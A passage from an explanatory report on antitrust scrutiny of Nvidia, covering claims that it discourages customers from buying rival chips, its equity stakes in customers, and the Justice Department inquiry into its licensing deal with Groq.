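A more serious allegation is that Nvidia punishes customers who buy from others. Ross, who then ran Groq, told the Wall Street Journal in February 2024 that some potential buyers would deny having met with Groq if Nvidia found out, because they feared slower GPU deliveries. Ross was a competitor repeating what others had told him, and he now works for Nvidia. Cerebras warns in its prospectus that competitors may use their market power to dissuade customers and suppliers, but it presents this as a risk and names no company. Nvidia has said that it wins on merit and that customers can choose whatever is best for them.

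Nvidia also invests in its customers. In the quarter to April 2026, it spent $18.6 billion on stakes that cannot be freely traded, mostly in private companies, up from $0.6 billion a year earlier. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Spent $70 Billion on Corporate Deals to Fuel Chip Demand* (2026) reports criticism of "circular deals", in which Nvidia puts money into companies such as OpenAI that then buy its GPUs. The $70 billion figure may be too high, because it seems to include purchases of marketable securities, which Nvidia's accounts do not separate into shares and ordinary bonds. The investments have not stopped OpenAI from signing the $20 billion contract with Cerebras or designing its own chip with Broadcom.

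Nvidia's licensing agreement with Groq has drawn the most official attention. The US Justice Department opened an inquiry shortly after the announcement and has sent Nvidia a formal request for information, according to Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026), which cites the New York Times. The department is examining whether Nvidia chose a licence to avoid the review a merger would have faced. It could impose a fine but is unlikely to try to undo the deal. Nvidia calls the Groq story an example of the American system "working as designed to promote innovation".

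*The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains why a case would be hard to prove. Antitrust enforcers mostly look for a change in who owns or runs a company, and Nvidia's licence gave it no such power over Groq. Groq still exists and can license its technology to others. Stanciuc adds that this could all hold even if Groq can no longer compete as it did before.

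Nvidia's accounts offer some support for the other side. Of the $17 billion, Nvidia recorded $2.5 billion as the value of the technology and $14.4 billion as goodwill, the part of a purchase price that a buyer cannot assign to any particular asset. American accounting rules let a company record goodwill only when it acquires a business, so Nvidia's accountants evidently treated the deal as more than a licence. Antitrust law applies different tests, so the accounting does not settle the antitrust question.

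Even if the department proves its case, that would not explain why Groq had trouble selling chips before 2025. Chinese antitrust regulators' preliminary findings against Nvidia, reported by Game Industry Library (2026), are even less relevant because they concern Nvidia's compliance with American export controls, which led it to sell weaker chips in China.
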